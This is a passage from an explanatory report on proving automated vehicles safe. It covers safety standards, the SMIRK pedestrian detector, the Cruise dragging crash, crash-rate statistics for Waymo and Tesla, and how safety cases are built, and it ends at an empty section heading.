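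ISO 21448 is a standard on the "safety of the intended functionality". It addresses functional insufficiencies, which are weaknesses in what a system can perceive or decide even when nothing has malfunctioned. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as over-reliance.

Under ISO 21448, engineers distinguish known hazardous scenarios from unknown ones. They test the system in the known ones and, if too much risk remains, change the design or restrict where people may use it. They also search for unknown ones, for instance by driving in varied conditions, and add each one they find to the known list. They can never find them all, so they stop when they judge the remaining risk small enough.

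SMIRK's requirements cover only upright pedestrians. Its developers left out people sitting or lying in the road, a known hazard. That is reasonable for a research demonstrator, but SMIRK's hazard analysis relies on the driver to brake for a person who has fallen over.

### Data as a specification

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) points out that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, does cover them. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the AI system and its models, while ISO 26262 still applies to the complete vehicle function and its conventional parts. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) lists what ISO/PAS 8800 adds, including checks on the quality and coverage of training and test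 data, and monitoring of the AI during use.

Data matters so much because a learned component has no written rules for what a pedestrian looks like. Before ISO/PAS 8800 existed, SMIRK's developers wrote requirements for the images. The images had to show pedestrians from 10 to 100 metres away, standing still or running at up to 15 km/h, from every angle and sometimes partly hidden. A box no more than 10 percent larger than necessary had to mark each person's position.

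Borg and colleagues generated 4,928 pedestrian scenarios using eight simulated figures, plus 100 scenarios with objects such as cones and cubes. They trained the network on three of the figures and tested it during development on two others. Engineers from another company then ran the final test with the remaining three: a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. If the tests had reused figures from the training images, the network could have scored well by memorising them.

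| Final test images | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

Without the anomaly filter, the network made too many false detections. The filter solved that problem, but it also rejected real pedestrians, and misses within 50 metres rose from 165 images to 2,927. The construction worker figure accounted for 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses, and his work clothes may have looked too different from the training images.

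If the worker appeared at close range as often as the other two figures did, the software missed him in about 8 percent of those images. That would exceed the 7 percent limit, but the limit applied to all three figures together, so the component passed.

Accepting more misses in return for fewer false alarms fits the original hazard rating, because a driver can brake for a pedestrian whom SMIRK has missed but cannot undo ghost braking. The same trade-off would be much harder to defend in a driverless car.

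### Errors per image and errors per encounter

A pedestrian's safety depends on whether the car brakes in time rather than on how many images the network gets wrong. At ten images a second, the network usually has several chances to detect someone, so a single miss may be harmless.

Suppose a network misses pedestrians in 3 percent of images. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the same pedestrian in five images in a row is 0.03⁵, or about 1 in 41 million. But the same error rate could arise because the network misses a few pedestrians in every image they appear in. The car would then fail to brake for about one pedestrian in 33.

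SMIRK's misses clustered. Without the filter, the network missed about 0.14 percent of pedestrian images within 80 metres. If those misses had been independent, about 0.002 percent of five-image sequences would have contained two or more misses. The actual share was 0.13 percent, nearly 70 times as high.

With the filter, it was 2.3 percent. Borg and colleagues allow 1 percent of such sequences in their requirement but 3 percent in their results, so the complete component passes only under the looser limit. Once the filter has rejected an object, SMIRK treats it as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter, so one wrong rejection can stop the car from braking for a person who is clearly visible in every later image.

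Tests of the whole braking system are better evidence of what happens when a car encounters a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues ran 25 pedestrian scenarios, four of them with the construction worker. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. Those two still counted as passes because the test required SMIRK to brake, whether or not it stopped in time.

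Borg and colleagues chose the 25 scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations of distance, speed, angle and other conditions so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. This is an efficient way to test, but it can miss a hazard that arises only when three or more conditions occur together.

### How far a network can be verified on its own

Even a well-tested component may have been tested against the wrong target. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into an error rate for each AI component. It argues that nobody has done this for Level 3 systems. SMIRK has the same gap. Its developers took the 93 percent target from a worked example in the guidance they were following and checked in simulation that it was workable, but did not derive it from an acceptable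 number of injuries.

Engineers could instead leave the network unchanged and verify a simpler program that monitors it. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor that checks an AI component against formal rules during operation and triggers a safe state if the component breaks them. This could work well when engineers can express the error as a rule. For example, a pedestrian who is 20 metres ahead in one image should not vanish in the next. It is less useful when the network never detected the pedestrian, because the monitor then needs its own source of information to detect the error. A monitor can also reject correct results, as SMIRK's filter did.

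Verifying parts is harder still if a single network turns camera images directly into driving commands. Such a network may never produce a list of pedestrians, which leaves testers no way to count how many it misses per image. Developers can train it to also output a list, but a correct list does not prove that the network uses it when deciding whether to brake. They can add a separate emergency braking system and test that on its own. Most of the evidence about the network itself has to come from tests of the complete car, and a retrained version may need those tests again.

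Language models raise a similar problem, because the carmaker may be unable to inspect a model that another company built. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds that the current methods in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are incomplete for language models in vehicles. It focuses on the difficulty of keeping the model's behaviour in line with human values and getting its answers quickly enough.

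Based on the recent work, engineers can measure how well a perception network performs on data they have chosen and catch some of its errors while the car is driving. They cannot yet show from the network alone that the car is safe enough.

### Two sensors with one weakness

The obvious remedy for an unreliable part is to add a second. ISO 26262 allows engineers to meet a level D requirement with two level B parts if the parts are sufficiently independent.

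Suppose a car has two sensors that each miss 1 object in 1,000, and it brakes if either sensor detects something. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same object once in a million. Now suppose that 5 percent of each sensor's misses have a shared cause, such as spray from a truck that blinds both:

shared misses = 0.05 × 1/1,000 = 5 in 100,000

coinciding independent misses = (0.95 × 1/1,000)² ≈ 0.09 in 100,000

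The total is about 5.1 in 100,000, roughly 50 times the rate for independent sensors. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause.

Making both sensors ten times as reliable would cut joint misses only by a factor of ten, compared with a factor of 100 if their misses were fully independent. A third sensor would hardly help if the same spray blinded it too. Reducing the shared portion of misses from 5 percent to 1 percent would cut joint misses by nearly four-fifths.

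Small tests may not reveal that the sensors' misses share a cause. In a test with 10,000 objects, engineers should expect only about 0.5 joint misses on average even with the shared cause, so they could easily see none and conclude that the sensors are independent. With a million objects, they would expect about 51 joint misses, compared with one if the sensors were independent.

Components can fail together because of shared data as well as shared physical causes. Two different networks may both miss wheelchair users if their developers trained them on the same images, and two planning programs may make the same mistake if they use the same faulty map.

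The benefit also depends on how the software combines the sensors. SMIRK brakes only if the radar and the camera software agree, so a miss by either one prevents braking. With the error rates above, such a system would miss nearly 2 objects in 1,000, about twice as many as one sensor alone, but it would have far fewer false alarms.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and filed the firm's partly redacted report with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened from that report and a legal review.

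The taxi had been waiting at a red light beside a human-driven Nissan. When the light turned green, both cars set off, and the pedestrian started to cross ahead of them against her signal. The taxi had been tracking her for about 30 seconds. Its software predicted that she would clear its lane in time, so the taxi kept accelerating. She did clear the lane, but then stopped in front of the Nissan.

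The software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan now suggested a collision between them, but the software was only checking whether either would get in the taxi's way.

The Nissan struck her at about 22 mph and threw her into the taxi's lane. While she was tumbling, the software repeatedly lost track of her or failed to classify her as a pedestrian. She landed face down 0.78 seconds before the taxi reached her. The software detected something in the road and sent a braking command a quarter of a second before impact. The taxi was still moving at 18.6 mph when it hit her, and its left front wheel ran over her.

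The taxi's next move depended on where its software located the impact. The collision detection system detected the impact but inferred its location from the latest tracking data. The taxi's body hid most of the woman from the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Only her raised leg was visible, pointing towards the next lane. The system placed her beside the taxi and recorded a side impact.

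The taxi would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but its rules for a side impact required it to stop in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but a map error made the software reject the position. The taxi started moving again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped.

The taxi dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them without recognising what they were. Her body resisted the movement, so the wheels turned at different rates. The system that monitors the taxi's condition detected the mismatch and stopped the taxi. Without this, Koopman notes, the taxi might have dragged her as far as 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

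### What the technical review found

Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. It identified the misclassification of the collision as a side impact as the root cause of the dragging, and the map error as a contributing factor. Koopman treats the case as an example of functional insufficiencies, the problem that ISO 21448 addresses.

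The software failed to classify the woman as a pedestrian, but this did not affect its response after the impact. It was programmed to treat any object as a person unless the object was a vehicle or similarly large. The taxi therefore drove on even though its software was already treating what it had hit as a person.

The collision system also relied on the same tracking data as the perception software to locate the impact, so it could not correct the tracking error. The wheel-speed check, which used different information, finally stopped the taxi.

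Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the Cruise taxi could have avoided hitting the pedestrian. Exponent says the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. Koopman has the better argument, because Exponent's claim is hard to reconcile with its own calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have been early enough. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. Koopman also recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible, because the company commissioned them to help it regain trust.

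Exponent's comparison with human drivers is more convincing. Most people would need longer than 0.78 seconds just to react, so an ordinary driver would probably have hit her too. But Exponent accepts that an alert driver would have noticed the impact and checked before driving on.

The dragging required an unusual combination of conditions, including a crash in the next lane, a fallen pedestrian whom the Cruise taxi's own body hid from its sensors, and a map error. Koopman quotes Cruise staff who called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". Testing each part separately, or conditions two at a time, could easily have failed to reveal the problem.

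However, Cruise did not need to predict this exact sequence. Koopman argues that after a crash, a car should not move until it has located every vulnerable person, including anyone who might be underneath it. In a shorter article, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), he says that waiting for confirmation from remote staff could have prevented the dragging. Either rule would have covered many accidents nobody had predicted.

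Waiting can cause problems, as it did when Waymo's cars stalled during the San Francisco power cut. Cruise designed the pull-over manoeuvre to get its cars out of active traffic and into a minimal risk condition. Koopman suggests that criticism of Cruise after its stranded cars blocked streets may have encouraged the company to make its cars move quickly after a collision. Pulling over is a sensible response to many minor crashes, but it is safe only if the software has ruled out that someone is under the car.

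### What became of Cruise

On October 24, 2023, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. The department said that when it met with Cruise the day after the crash, the company failed to disclose that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise maintained that it had played or tried to play the full video, but acknowledged that its staff had not explained what had happened.

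Cruise stopped its driverless service and recalled 950 vehicles. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs, and the company laid off 24 percent of its employees. In December 2024, General Motors announced it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business and focus on driver assistance for private cars.

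## Estimating the error rate of the whole system

Engineers estimate how often a complete car will hurt someone on real streets by counting events over a known amount of driving, because tests of separate parts cannot show this. The result depends heavily on which events they count.

### What to count

Crashes per million miles is the most direct measure, and splitting them by severity makes it more useful. Minor collisions are common but reveal little about serious harm. Waymo estimates that 41 percent of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Serious injuries matter far more, but a safe fleet may drive tens of millions of miles before it has a handful of them. Crash counts also leave out harm without a collision. The Verge Today describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin,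 and notes that such incidents rarely appear in federal crash data.

A disengagement occurs when the automation stops driving and a person takes over, whichever of them initiated it. An intervention is a disengagement that the person initiates. Both happen much more often than crashes, so a developer can see a trend after thousands of miles instead of millions. But a nervous test driver intervenes more than a relaxed one, and a company can lower its count by choosing easier routes. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, describes a partial remedy, which is to work out afterwards what the car would have done if nobody had intervened.

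In a supervised car, the intervention count also leaves out every error the driver missed. If owners intervene less often, the software may have improved or they may be catching a smaller share of its errors, and the count alone does not show which.

Violations per encounter measures how often a car breaks a rule in a particular situation, such as the share of stopped school buses it passes illegally. It can expose a weakness that an average over all miles would hide. However, it covers only the situations somebody has thought to list. Outsiders also rarely know the number of encounters; a video of a robotaxi passing a school bus, for example, does not show how many other robotaxis stopped.

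### How many miles without a death

Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a fatality. If the chance of a death in any one mile is *r*, the chance of a record that clean is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn) when *r* is small. Setting this chance at 5 percent gives the number of miles needed:

e^(−rn) = 0.05

rn = ln 20 ≈ 3

n ≈ 3/r

If a system drives about 3/*r* miles without an event, its event rate is below *r* per mile with 95 percent confidence. The rule applies to any rare event, and exposure can be counted in encounters instead of miles.

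Kalra and Paddock calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than the US rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

NHTSA (2026) estimates the rate for 2025 at 1.10, which brings the requirement to 272 million miles. For the first half of 2026, FOX 9's *Minnesota traffic deaths rise in first half of 2026* (2026) gives the agency's early estimate as 1.02. If that held for a full year, the requirement would rise to 294 million miles, because a lower rate among human drivers makes the test harder to pass.

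A single death during the test raises the required distance from 3/r to about 4.7/r, or 431 million miles at the 2025 rate. Passing the test shows only that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the cars' fatality rate were 20 percent lower than that of human drivers, a developer would need more than 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of showing that they are safer. Estimating a fatality rate near the human one to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles.

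"Driving to Safety" concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. That still holds. Waymo has now driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, but those miles could not have shown in advance that removing the driver was safe.

### When the software changes

The 3/r rule assumes that the rate stays constant, but developers keep changing the software. Suppose a company drives 17 million miles a month, about Waymo's average for the first half of 2026, and releases a new version every month. If only the newest version's miles count, a month without a death shows only that the death rate is below about 18 per 100 million miles. That limit is 16 times the human rate, so the company would replace each version before driving enough miles to prove it safe.

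Waymo instead pools the miles from all its versions. It argues that recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown, and that splitting the data by version would leave too few events for each one. Researchers also pool data from different manufacturers' emergency braking systems when they study how the technology affects road safety.

A crash rate pooled across software versions is a reasonable measure of the fleet's record so far, but it is much weaker evidence about the version now on the road. If last month's release had doubled the rate of injury crashes, Waymo's pooled rate would have risen by only about 6 percent.

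How much of the old driving record still applies should depend on what changed. A new parking routine leaves most of the evidence about how the car handles red lights valid, but a retrained perception network could affect almost anything the car does. Moving the car to different roads raises the same problem, since millions of miles on city streets are poor evidence of how safely it drives on freeways.

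### Simulated and staged driving

Road testing is slow because dangerous situations are rare. Suppose another driver cuts in sharply once every 1,000 miles, and an automated car crashes in one of every 10,000 such cut-ins. On the road, that is one crash every 10 million miles. A simulator can skip the uneventful driving and run 10,000 cut-ins one after another. Engineers then convert the result into a rate per mile:

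crashes per mile = encounters per mile × crashes per encounter

They do this for each type of situation and add up the results. If they assume cut-ins happen half as often as they really do, they will also halve the estimated number of crashes from cut-ins. A situation missing from their list adds nothing to the estimate, however dangerous it is.

*TeraSim* (2025) generates continuous traffic in which unexpected conflicts can arise, to avoid relying on a fixed list of scenarios. It reports one crash every 240 miles across about 6,000 episodes with the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, which it estimates at about 2,000 times the rate of an average human driver.

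The planning module received perfect information about traffic lights and surrounding objects, so the estimate leaves out perception errors, which could make the real system perform worse. But simulated drivers may be worse than real ones at avoiding a car that makes a mistake. The crash rate alone cannot show whether the simulation overestimates or underestimates the real risk.

Engineers have to check the simulator against real driving. They can replay a recorded trip and see whether the simulated car brakes when the real one did, or compare its stopping distances with measurements on a track. They can also check whether simulated traffic produces realistic speeds, gaps and near misses. The most demanding check is to predict how often some event will occur over a fleet's next few million miles, then count how often it does. A simulator that passes on dry roads may still produce inaccurate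 camera images when there is spray.

Staged tests on a closed track use real sensors and tyres, which removes some of these doubts, but each run takes time. By the 3/r rule, 30 successful runs of a scenario show only that its failure rate is below about 10 percent.

Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent of them when it replaced the one who had to respond. This is good evidence that the software avoids some deadly human mistakes. The simulation cannot reveal mistakes that only software makes, because a sample of human crashes doesn't contain any. For example, a person who has just run someone over would rarely drive on as the Cruise taxi did.

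### Waymo compared with human drivers

Waymo publishes the longest driverless record, with 271.3 million miles to June 2026. Of these, 92 million were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles and the rest in Austin and Atlanta. The comparison covers only surface streets and counts every crash regardless of fault.

| Vehicles in crashes, per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
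|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

The three intervals in the table were calculated from Waymo's rounded results and allow for chance, but not for error in the human benchmark. The top interval is the widest because Waymo's figures imply only about three crashes with serious injuries, compared with 58 expected from human drivers.

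Waymo's advantage is greatest at intersections, where its cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with a benchmark of 404. They were in seven injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with a benchmark of 93. The improvement was smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 compared with 169, probably because a car can do less to stop another driver from hitting it.

Waymo's researchers described their method in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Their newest peer-reviewed comparison covers 56.7 million miles, and the company has applied the same method to later data.

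The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers for 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. Allowing only for chance variation in a count of 64 crashes, the reduction could be anywhere from roughly 60 to 76 percent. The rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, but Collision Repair Mag notes that Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, a distance in which human drivers would have had about two such crashes.

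According to Smart Cities Dive, IIHS found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles rear-ended them 40 percent less often. Robotaxis may still get hit from behind when they brake abruptly to avoid a collision, but any such crashes have not cancelled the benefit.

Mileage data are missing for most other companies, so the preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage. It used crash reports from every company that files them. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated car hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times that another vehicle hit it from behind. For human drivers, the two are equally common.

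Such a comparison cannot show whether a fleet crashes more or less often. It also depends on crash descriptions written by the companies. Jang used a language model to classify these descriptions, and it identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which point-of-contact data showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle. For the rear-end result, Jang used the contact data instead.

Waymo's fatal crash rate cannot yet be compared with that of human drivers. Waymo groups fatal crashes with serious injuries and says it has driven too few miles to analyse them separately. Its total mileage is almost exactly the 272 million miles that the 3/r rule requires, but the rule applies only if nobody died in a crash involving its cars. A fair comparison would also need a fatality rate for the same city streets, because the national rate includes freeways and country roads.

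A large enough improvement would show up fairly soon, though. If Waymo's true fatality rate were 80 percent below the national rate, about 570 million miles of driving would give a better than 80 percent chance of showing that Waymo's rate was lower. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). At its pace in the first half of 2026, it would reach 570 million around the end of 2027.

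### Is the human benchmark fair?

The estimated human rate of injury crashes would have to be 5.6 times the true rate for Waymo's advantage to disappear. Most of the objections are valid but concern effects smaller than this.

The benchmark includes drunk drivers, people reading their phones and cars without modern safety features. A passenger might reasonably want a robotaxi to be safer than a sober, attentive driver in a new car. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on existing traffic, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

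*Credibility-Weighted Pricing* summarises a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall. Compared with only the newest human-driven cars, it still had 86 and 90 percent fewer, respectively. The newness of Waymo's cars therefore explains little of the gap, but the effect of drivers' sobriety and attention remains unknown.

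Differences in driving conditions between Waymo's cars and human drivers are harder to correct for. Waymo uses human crash data from the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Crash rates are higher at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. A taxi company can also suspend service during a flood, while the human crash data include people who drove through it.

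The benchmark for injury crashes ranges from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's rate stays between 0.52 and 0.86 in every city. Waymo's percentage reductions therefore differ between cities mainly because the benchmarks differ. If San Francisco had the Los Angeles benchmark of 2.49, Waymo's reduction there would be 73 percent instead of 90 percent.

Robotaxi crashes are also more likely to be reported, because companies have to report even a scratch, while many human drivers never call the police. IIHS judged that only 22 percent of 736 automated-vehicle crashes would normally have led to a police report (Carrier Management, 2026). Comparing all 736 with police-reported human crashes would therefore make robotaxis look much worse than they are.

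For injury crashes, the correction favours Waymo because it raises the human rate. The company assumes that 32 percent of these crashes go unreported, but this share may differ between cities. Without the correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent. Its comparison for airbag crashes uses no correction and still shows an 82 percent reduction.

Towing can overstate the severity of a crash because companies tow automated cars that can no longer drive themselves, even if the damage is slight. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow and 159 in which the other vehicle did.

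Empty cars complicate the injury figures as well. A robotaxi between trips has nobody inside who could be injured, whereas a human-driven car always has a driver. Jang found injuries in 28 percent of all driverless cars' crashes, 44 percent of driverless cars' crashes with a passenger aboard, and 66 percent of human drivers' crashes. By this estimate, empty cars account for about 42 percent of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that cause injuries.

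Waymo points out that it counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that the airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Whether to adjust for empty cars depends on the question, because an empty car benefits a city that wants fewer injuries but not a passenger choosing a ride. If Waymo's injury crashes increased in line with Jang's figures for occupied cars, its reduction would be about 72 percent. Removing the under-reporting correction as well would lower it to about 59 percent.

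These adjustments are rough, and Jang's occupied cars may have driven different routes from the empty ones. Still, the adjustments show that "82 percent" is more precise than the evidence justifies. The evidence is much stronger for the conclusion that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes on the streets where they operate.

### Tesla's figures

Tesla's figures need more caution, because a driver supervises most of its automated miles. A crash rate for FSD (Supervised) measures the software and the driver together, so it does not show how often the software would crash unsupervised. A fair comparison would also have to account for the age of the cars and the roads where owners use FSD.

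Tesla's robotaxis provide more direct but limited evidence. The service began in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each accompanied by a human safety monitor, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Fortune (2026) estimates that the cars had driven 800,000 miles by mid-January, or about 57,000 miles per crash. Tesla's own safety reports give one minor collision every 229,000 miles for the average driver, which makes the robotaxis about four times worse. They are eight times worse than the national figure of one crash every 500,000 miles, according to Fortune.

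The factor of eight is too high. It assumes a baseline of one crash every 500,000 miles, which is close to the national number of crashes per mile. But most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so a fleet's crashes should be compared with the number of crashed vehicles per mile. Waymo's explanation of its method gives 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles for the United States in 2022. Using crashed vehicles reduces the factor from eight to about five. TechSpot uses a baseline of one crash every 200,000 miles to allow for unreported crashes, which puts the robotaxis' crash rate at about 3.5 times the baseline.

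Tesla's 14 crashes include minor ones that nobody would report to the police. If the 22 percent that IIHS found for other companies applied to Tesla, about three of the 14 would count as police-reportable. That is 3.8 per million miles, close to the human figure of 3.3, although with only three crashes the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 11. The safety monitors may also have prevented some crashes. The early record therefore doesn't support the claim that Tesla's robotaxis are eight times worse than human drivers, or that they are safer.

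Tesla made the crashes harder to judge by withholding its descriptions of them as confidential. *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026), from the small trade blog EVXL, reports that Tesla amended one crash report five months later to add minor injuries and hospitalisation. Tesla has since released the descriptions for all 17 incidents to date, according to *Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record*, from the blog of the vendor Basenor.

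Tesla reported two robotaxi collisions in the month to mid-July 2026, and in both, another driver hit a stationary Tesla. EVwire's *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (2026) counts this as a month in which Tesla caused no crashes. This is encouraging but weak evidence. If the fleet had driven 500,000 miles that month, the 3/r rule would only put the rate of crashes it causes below six per million miles.

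### The Santa Monica collision

To judge whether the car handled a single crash well, which a rate cannot show, a developer can ask what a good human driver would have done. Waymo's research sets a higher standard than the average driver by modelling one who is sober and already looking at the danger, which it calls NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict").

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes a queue of five cars in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the car ahead. The Waymo car had been travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone. It braked but struck her near its right headlight. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

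Suppose she became visible 25 feet ahead, about one second away at 17 mph, and that any driver brakes hard once they react. A driver who takes 0.8 seconds to react hits her at about 13 mph, and one who takes 0.5 seconds hits her at about 5 mph. Software that reacts in under 0.5 seconds does better than both modelled drivers.

A comparison of this kind usually starts when the danger appears and gives the modelled driver the car's own speed. It therefore leaves out whether a careful person would have been driving more slowly past a school with a queue of cars at the kerb. The limit was 15 mph in an adjacent zone that ended about 40 feet before the crash site. At that speed, the slower of the two modelled drivers would hit her at about 8 mph, and at 10 mph would stop with about 8 feet to spare.

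The model is therefore a fair test of reactions but not of anticipation, and in this example a lower speed matters more than faster reactions. The car's braking alone is not enough to clear it. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause in its preliminary account, and NHTSA opened its own evaluation of the crash.

### Low crash rates and repeated failures

The Los Angeles Times reports that California called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" when it barred them from freeways. Their crash rate per million miles was falling, but they could still have been an imminent hazard.

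Suppose a robotaxi encounters a closed lane once every 20,000 miles and wrongly enters one in five. If one in 100 of these errors injures someone, the fault causes one injury crash every 10 million miles. Even a 20% failure rate at closed lanes would therefore raise a rate like Waymo's only from 0.67 to 0.77 injury crashes per million miles, still far below the human benchmark of 3.77.

Waymo's published comparison could not have revealed the freeway problem. It excludes freeways, and the cars that drove into the Route 101 closure did not hit anything.

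As in Los Angeles, growth in mileage can raise the number of incidents nationally even as the rate falls. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that incidents with injury or property damage involving US automated vehicles fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles between 2024 and 2025, while the miles driven rose by a factor of about 3.3. The total number of these incidents therefore nearly doubled. These figures are approximate because the mileage is partly extrapolated.

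A regulator needs the failure rate per encounter to judge recurring faults such as those at school buses and work zones. By the 3/r rule, showing that a car mishandles fewer than one in 1,000 lane closures takes about 3,000 closures without an error. If the car meets one closure every 20,000 miles, that would take 60 million miles of driving, or far fewer if the company stages realistic closures on a test track.

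## Deciding that the system may be released

Crash rates, simulations and component tests each show only part of whether a car is ready for the road, so developers have to combine them to reach a decision. They do this in a safety case, which is like the one for SMIRK, the simulated braking system, but covers the whole vehicle.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

The best-known standard for safety cases is UL 4600, which Koopman helped to write and the American standards body UL first published in 2020. A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the vehicle yields to pedestrians at night". Evidence is a test result, analysis or driving record that bears on the claim. An argument is an explanation of why the evidence, if sound, makes the claim true. Developers divide broad claims into narrower ones until they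 can support each directly with evidence.

The UL 4600 standard lists many hazards and common mistakes, which the developer must address or explain why they do not apply. Someone independent of the developer's team must assess the result. The developer must also choose measurements, called safety performance indicators, that would show after release if a claim was false. The standard sets no maximum crash rate, and no US federal rule requires companies to follow it.

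### One branch of a safety case

Suppose a developer wants to run driverless taxis on lit city streets at up to 35 mph and claims that they yield to pedestrians at night. It might divide the claim as follows (the evidence is invented):

| Narrower claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The software detects pedestrians early enough for the car to stop | Track tests in which it detected every pedestrian from at least 35 metres away |
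| It predicts which pedestrians will step into the road | Its predictions for 50,000 recorded night crossings, compared with what the people did |
| The car slows or stops for them | 300 staged night crossings without a failure |
| The car stops driving if the street becomes too dark | Simulated failures of the street lights |

If a car detects pedestrians at 35 metres, a reviewer could start by checking whether it can stop within that distance. At 35 mph, a car that takes half a second to react travels about 8 metres before it brakes. On a dry road it might need another 17 metres to stop, or 25 in total. On a wet road, with braking a little over half as strong, it needs about 38 metres in total and would hit the pedestrian. The developer could fix this by limiting the car to 30 mph in the rain, which cuts the stopping distance to about 29 metres. But rain and reflected headlights may also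 shorten the detection distance, so the reviewer should ask for wet-weather tests.

By the 3/r rule, the 300 staged crossings show only that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. If 1,000 taxis each meet ten crossing pedestrians a night, there could still be up to about 100 failures every night. In many of these the pedestrian would step back unharmed, but the developer has to show that.

Test results also depend on who is crossing the road. SMIRK met its overall target even though it often missed the construction worker. The reviewer should therefore ask for separate results for people in dark clothes, children, wheelchair users and anyone lying in the road.

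The main claim could be false even if all four narrower claims are true. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van may first become visible 10 metres ahead, when even a perfect detector would see them too late. The car would have to slow down before it saw anyone, and nothing in the table covers that. More test data of the same kind would not fix this, because the fault is in the argument.

The reviewer should ask what would make the developer withdraw its safety claim. For example, the developer might commit to suspending night service if pedestrians have to jump out of the way more than once in 100,000 encounters. Without such a threshold, the developer can dismiss each incident as an exception.

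### Who checks the developer

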